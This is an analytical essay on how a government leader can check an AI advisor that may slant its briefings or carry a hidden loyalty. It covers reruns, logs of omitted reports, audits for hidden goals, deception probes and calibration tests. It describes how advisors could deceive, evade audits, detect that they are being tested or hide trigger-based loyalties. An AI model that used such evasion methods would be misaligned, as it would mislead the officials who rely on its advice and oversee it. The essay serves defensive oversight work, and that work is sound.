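Governments had to deal with one-sided advice long before AI. George (1972) argued in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* that presidents should turn disagreements among their officials into organized debate. This requires the president to make sure that someone argues for each serious option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and catch malfunctions in the process before they affect the decision.

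In one of George's nine malfunctions, a president depends on a single channel of information. In another, advisors settle their differences in private and present a unanimous recommendation. AI could cause either without anyone intending it. If the defense and foreign ministries both prepare their arguments with the system that briefs the leader, the leader will hear two advocates who share one source of information. The ministries may also agree because the system gave both the same recommendation. But AI could also help with the problem of unequal resources, since a small ministry with its own system could analyze as many reports as a large one.

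Israel's experience in 1973, which was much like the mobilization case, shows the danger of relying on one assessor. Egypt prepared an attack under cover of an exercise, and Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely until shortly before it began. An official inquiry criticized the government for depending on this one service for its estimates. Israel then strengthened intelligence assessment elsewhere in the government, and military intelligence set up a department to argue against its own prevailing view. This department did not prevent another surprise attack in October 2023, though one such failure can't show how many smaller mistakes it corrected.

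A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The evidence for using one is moderately favorable. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with advice from a single expert. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of three decades of research, concludes that devil's advocates help somewhat against conformity but are difficult to use well. George was one of its two authors, so he was partly reviewing his own proposal.

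People discount objections they know somebody has to make. James Thomson, a former White House official, wrote in 1968 that the Johnson administration had treated George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalation in Vietnam, as its official devil's advocate. After Ball spoke, his colleagues felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. His objections were sincere, but giving him this role made them easier to dismiss. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced sincere disagreement came up with more original ideas than those who faced someone playing devil's advocate.

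A leader knows that an AI told to play devil's advocate against the first advisor will object whatever the evidence is. The first advisor can anticipate this too and exaggerate to compensate, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's model. A leader would learn more from a second advisor that studies the original reports without seeing the first advisor's conclusion and is free to agree with it. If that second advisor disagreed, the leader would have a reason to look at the evidence again.

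## Defenses the doctrine recommends and checks on the advisor itself

Russian writers have also considered how to defend against reflexive control. According to Thomas, many Russian scientists consider a detailed information security doctrine one of the most important defenses, and Russia adopted one in September 2000. But a government would normally count its AI advisor among the systems that such a doctrine protects. To guard against the advisor itself, a leader can make it harder for the advisor to get what a controller needs according to the theory, such as a detailed picture of the target and influence over what the target reads.

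Every such defense has a drawback. To compare them, suppose the leader in the mobilization case has two options. Mobilizing is worth 100 if an attack comes and 0 if it doesn't. A limited precaution, such as putting the border brigades on alert, is worth 50 either way. The leader should then mobilize when the chance of attack is above 50%, as before. Suppose also that 30 out of 100 situations are real attacks. A leader with an honest and fully informed advisor would mobilize in those 30 and take the precaution in the other 70, for an average of 65. A leader who always took the precaution would average 50.

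### Making the leader harder to steer

In Thomas's account, a controller can exploit a commander's biography, habits and psychological weaknesses. A leader could keep much of this from an AI advisor. Staff could submit questions without saying who wants to know, ask about every border instead of only the one that worries the leader, and clear the advisor's memory of earlier conversations. The leader could also ask for an estimate rather than a recommendation, and withhold the threshold for mobilizing.

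In the courtroom model, keeping the leader's threshold secret greatly reduces needless mobilizations. An advisor who wants mobilization and knows that the threshold is 50% can get it in 60 situations out of 100. If the advisor knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, its best plan is to raise an alarm convincing enough for either, which it can do in about 43 situations. Real attacks account for 30 situations in both cases, so secrecy cuts needless mobilizations from 30 to about 13. However, an honest advisor also knows less about what matters to the leader, so it may give too little prominence to the report the leader most needs. The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because experiments on AI persuasion have found only mixed evidence that knowing about the target makes an AI more persuasive.

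Keeping some sources that the advisor doesn't handle is probably more dependable. Suppose the leader ignores the advisor and mobilizes only when a friendly government confirms the threat. As in the earlier example, that government confirms 60% of real attacks and mistakes 10% of exercises for attacks. The leader would mobilize before 18 of the 30 attacks and during 7 of the 70 exercises, for an average of 55.5. That is well below 65, but nothing the advisor writes can lower it. A second opinion that the advisor can't predict serves a similar purpose. Separate sources cost money, though, and require people with security clearances and time to read them.

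Varying procedures makes the leader's staff harder to predict. Chotikul notes that controllers should avoid repeating their techniques, so that the opponent can't work out the method and counter it. She traces the idea partly to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held that "only variety can destroy variety". A leader can use the same advice in defense. If staff check the original reports only on Mondays, an advisor could slant its briefings on other days. If they roll a die every morning and check when it shows a six, an advisor that slants ten briefings will face at least one check 84% of the time. Staff who keep changing *how* they check will make mistakes and have trouble comparing one month with the next, so it is better to vary only the timing.

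Ionov's controller tries to shorten the time available for a decision. A leader can respond with a rule against taking irreversible steps on the night a briefing describes them as urgent. Suppose the leader puts the chance of attack at 60%, and a satellite will settle the question tomorrow. Mobilizing tonight is worth 60 on average. If mobilizing a day late is still worth 80 in an attack, and not mobilizing is worth 50 when no attack comes, waiting is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. Waiting is better as long as late mobilization is worth more than about 67 in an attack. The rule therefore suits a country whose border brigades can hold out for a day. It also needs a deadline, because the neighbor's intelligence service would benefit if the leader kept waiting.

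The leader can also set the criteria for mobilizing before the briefings begin, with help from people rather than the advisor. This makes it harder for the advisor to change, during a crisis, how bad a needless mobilization seems or which warning signs count. But written criteria can't cover everything, and if they leak, the neighbor knows what to hide. An army that knows the leader is watching for field hospitals will set them up last. The leader could still depart from the criteria but record the reason each time, so that staff can later check whether the departures all favored the same choice.

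### Guaranteed results

The *principle of guaranteed results*, which Lefebvre's critics invoked against him in the 1960s, is also a defense against reflexive control. The leader picks the option whose worst possible result is best.

| Option | If an attack comes | If it is an exercise | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited precaution | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A leader who follows the principle takes the precaution, and no report about the neighbor can change that choice because the calculation doesn't use any. Chausov intended his risk measure, the expected result minus the guaranteed one, for controllers, but it gives the same ranking when a leader applies it to the danger of being steered. Mobilizing in the expectation of an attack has a risk of 100 − 0 = 100, and the precaution has a risk of 50 − 50 = 0. A low figure means only that a false report can do little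 damage. An option worth 10 in every case would also have a risk of 0, but it would be a bad choice because the precaution guarantees 50.

The cost of the principle is 50 whenever the attack is real. Whether this is worth paying depends on what is wrong with the advisor. These are the averages per situation, if 30% of the situations are attacks:

| Advisor | Leader who believes the advisor | Leader who always takes the precaution |
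|---|---|---|
| Honest and fully informed | 65 | 50 |
| Always reports an attack | 30 | 50 |
| Always reports an exercise | 50 | 50 |

The principle gains the leader 20 on average against an advisor that always reports an attack, but nothing against the neighbor's service, which wants to prevent mobilization. A leader who always takes the precaution never mobilizes, so the service gets what it wants even without an advisor.

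As in the earlier example of possible tampering, a leader who isn't sure about the advisor should still believe it unless the chance that it reports an attack every day is above 3 in 7. Most governments presumably trust their advisors more than that, or they would not have installed them. Always taking the precaution therefore gives up a lot to guard against a fairly unlikely problem.

The protection also depends on who draws up the table. Novikov describes models in which each decision-maker considers a set of possible worlds and picks the action with the best worst result among them. A controller in these models steers by ruling worlds out, but an advisor could also steer a cautious leader by adding one. Suppose it mentions a tiny but real risk that brigades on alert could start an accidental clash, a result worth −20. The guaranteed result of the precaution falls from 50 to −20, below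 the 0 for mobilizing. A leader who follows the principle strictly, and doesn't ask whether mobilizing could also cause a clash, will now mobilize, even if the risk is one in a million, because the principle ignores probabilities. A leader who wants the principle's protection has to settle the list of possibilities beforehand, like the other criteria.

The principle may work best as a minimum. The leader could order the precaution as soon as any large exercise begins, and mobilize only if some of the evidence comes from a source other than the advisor.

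### Why suspicion isn't enough

Trying to reason at a higher rank of reflection than the advisor may not protect a leader, because the theory also covers targets who know about reflexive control. Reid's ninth mechanism is control over an opponent who is using reflexive control.

Suppose a leader discovers that the neighbor's service controls the advisor and is using it to prevent mobilization. The leader decides to do the opposite of whatever the advisor recommends. Once the service notices this, it has the advisor recommend mobilizing, and the leader doesn't mobilize. A leader who always does the opposite is as easy to control as one who always obeys. The leader could reason one layer further, but so could the service. The safest response is to stop reacting to the advisor and decide from other sources, which doesn't require guessing how many layers deep the service is reasoning.

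Russian mathematicians have found limits to the value of higher ranks. Novikov reports that in one class of two-person games, players gain nothing by going beyond rank 2. Under a certain condition, an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs can make any available action an equilibrium. A leader with unlimited suspicion could therefore justify almost anything.

Novikov and Chkhartishvili call informational control "concordant" when the controller tells people that it is shaping their information and they trust its messages anyway. They say this requires specific conditions. For example, a leader might know that an AI advisor's manufacturer wants the government to rely more on the advisor, but still trust the advisor's border reports because they have always proved accurate.

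### Running the same briefing twice

A government can copy its AI advisor, show each copy a slightly different report and compare their advice, which Soviet officers could not do with an enemy general. It can also keep everything the advisor read and wrote, and perhaps examine the system's internal workings.

Checking an AI advisor doesn't require suspecting it first, just as banks require two signatures on large payments without accusing their clerks of theft. In October 2026, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella argued that companies should treat AI models as possible insider risks, much as they would a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence, The Next Web reported.

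Staff can test for sycophancy by varying what the leader wants and expects. To look for other goals, they can keep the facts the same but change whose interests are at stake. For example, one briefing could say that the government plans to renew the advisor's contract, and another that it plans to replace the advisor. Both would include the same reports from the border, so the advisor should give the same estimates.

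One run of each version is weak evidence, because a language model's answers vary from run to run even with the same version. If the advisor recommends mobilizing in 6 out of 10 runs with one version and 4 out of 10 with the other, the difference could easily be chance. A gap between 60 out of 100 and 40 out of 100 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Staff can do 200 runs overnight, but they should use many different past crises, since 200 runs of one crisis show only how the advisor handles that one.

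CrowdStrike, a US security company, published a test of this kind in November 2025. It asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write code, sometimes adding politically sensitive details that were irrelevant to the task. Without such details, about 19% of the code had security vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, about 27% did. CrowdStrike suggested that the difference could be an accidental result of training, and did not conclude that anyone had planned it. A comparison like this can show that an advisor serves some principals worse than others, but finding the reason takes further work.

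The changed detail has to be one that an honest advisor would ignore. Swapping the neighbor's name for another country's can fail this requirement, because a country that has invaded twice in thirty years warrants a higher estimate than one that never has.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to use simulated "military ranges" to test whether systems still follow their operators' intent under time pressure and when a conflict could escalate. The tests need to be realistic because some models can detect when they are being tested. Staff could make detection harder by building the tests from real briefings with as few changes as possible and mixing them into the advisor's daily work.

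Reruns can miss two kinds of problem. An advisor that calls everything routine will do so in both versions, so the comparison will show no difference. A secret loyalty that depends on a trigger will stay hidden unless a test happens to include the trigger.

### Logs of what the advisor left out

Selective disclosure is hard to detect from a briefing alone, but easier to detect with a list of everything the advisor read. Software outside the advisor should keep this list, because an advisor that withholds a report from the leader could also leave it out of its own records.

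Suppose the advisor reads 400 reports a day and uses 20. Staff pick 20 of the remaining 380 at random and read them. If the advisor is withholding five important reports, the staff have about a 24% chance of finding at least one that day. If it withholds five every day and the staff repeat the check, the chance rises to 93% after ten days. The check takes perhaps an hour or two of an analyst's time each day, much less than redoing all the advisor's work, but it depends on the analyst recognizing an important report on sight. Ten days may also be too long in a border crisis, so the checks have to begin before one.

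Staff can also use the log to find patterns in what the advisor omits. Any two-page briefing leaves out both alarming and reassuring reports. But if staff sort a month's omissions and find that the advisor left out 30% of the reassuring reports and 90% of the alarming ones, they have good reason to suspect a slant, even if each omission is defensible on its own. The log should also include the advisor's searches, although it can't show what the advisor never looked for. In the earlier example with ten warning signs, it would show that the advisor checked all ten and reported only the three that were present.

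Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to require AI systems to write out their reasoning before they answer, as many models already do, in a form that people can read and that faithfully reflects how the system reached its answer. Faithfulness is the difficult part. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are old now, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Written reasoning that reveals a slant is therefore strong evidence against an advisor, but reasoning that reveals none is only weak evidence in its favor.

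### Audits for hidden goals

Auditors can look for a hidden goal directly, without waiting for it to affect a briefing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training. They then asked four teams that didn't know the goal to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

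A government that rents its advisor from a company usually has the same limited access as the fourth team. It could demand more access in the contract, but companies guard their models and training data closely, and a company that had built in a secret loyalty would be the least likely to cooperate.

Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) made audits easier to compare with *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models didn't admit to their behaviors when asked directly. An AI investigator tried to discover each behavior using different tools, and it did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. This helps governments that lack access to a model's internals, because they can still use such tools. However, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behavior, and additional training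 against confessing made the behavior harder to find. Someone who builds a loyalty into a leader's AI advisor can choose the method that is hardest to detect and test it against the published audits beforehand.

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In the *AuditBench* tests, interpretability tools sometimes helped, but less than varied questioning did. They may be more useful for continuous monitoring. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can inspect. When they set the detector to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, including one test in which the model hid insider trading from its manager.

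Suppose one of a year's 300 briefings is deceptive. A detector this good would almost certainly flag it, along with about three honest ones. Only about one flag in four would be correct, but staff could easily investigate four briefings a year. The detector may not perform as well on real briefings, and the researchers did not yet consider it a robust defense. It also learned to recognize dishonest answers, so it might not react to a briefing that contained only true statements chosen to mislead.

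### Judging the advisor by results

The most obvious check is to record the advisor's estimates and compare them with what happens. This could detect a slant from any cause, including a constant one that reruns would miss, but it is slow.

Suppose an advisor reports 45% whenever the evidence supports 60%. Staff would need the outcomes of about 70 such estimates to have an 80% chance of noticing this, while accepting a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest advisor. No leader will face enough border crises to check an advisor's estimates about them this way.

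People also learn poorly from delayed results. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command one side in a naval battle game. One AI advisor recommended how many of their five aircraft to use for defense, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end.

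The timing of the defense affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time, which was not what the defensive advisor recommended. After a bad game, players who kept the same defensive approach often switched from attacking early to attacking late, which affected the score less. After a good game, they mostly kept the same attack timing. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defense, so they held aircraft back but didn't change how they used them to defend.

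The study is small, and its measure of the best strategy is what scored well in these games. The researchers also inferred blame from what players did next, and didn't analyze the players' answers to questions about the advisors' mistakes. Still, the players had much better conditions for learning than a leader does. They played six games in about an hour, with only two advisors and a running score. A leader surprised by an attack has months of briefings to look back on, and might dismiss the defense minister while keeping the advisor whose summaries misled them both. If the leader asks the advisor what went wrong, the advisor can also influence whom the leader blames.

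Sometimes results never expose an advisor's error. Novikov calls an equilibrium stable if everyone observes what they expected, and points out that a stable equilibrium can rest on false beliefs. Suppose an advisor exaggerates every threat. The leader mobilizes, no attack comes, and the advisor credits the mobilization with deterring it. Because this matches what the advisor predicted, the leader doesn't discover the exaggeration, and the same thing will happen the next year.

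Staff can speed up the check by having the advisor make many small forecasts, such as whether a certain convoy will move by Friday. Seventy of these might take only a few weeks. Staff can also test the advisor on past crises if the outcomes weren't in its training data. Both methods should reveal a general tendency to reassure fairly quickly. They work less well against an advisor that is accurate about convoys and slants only the estimate leaders use to decide whether to mobilize the country.
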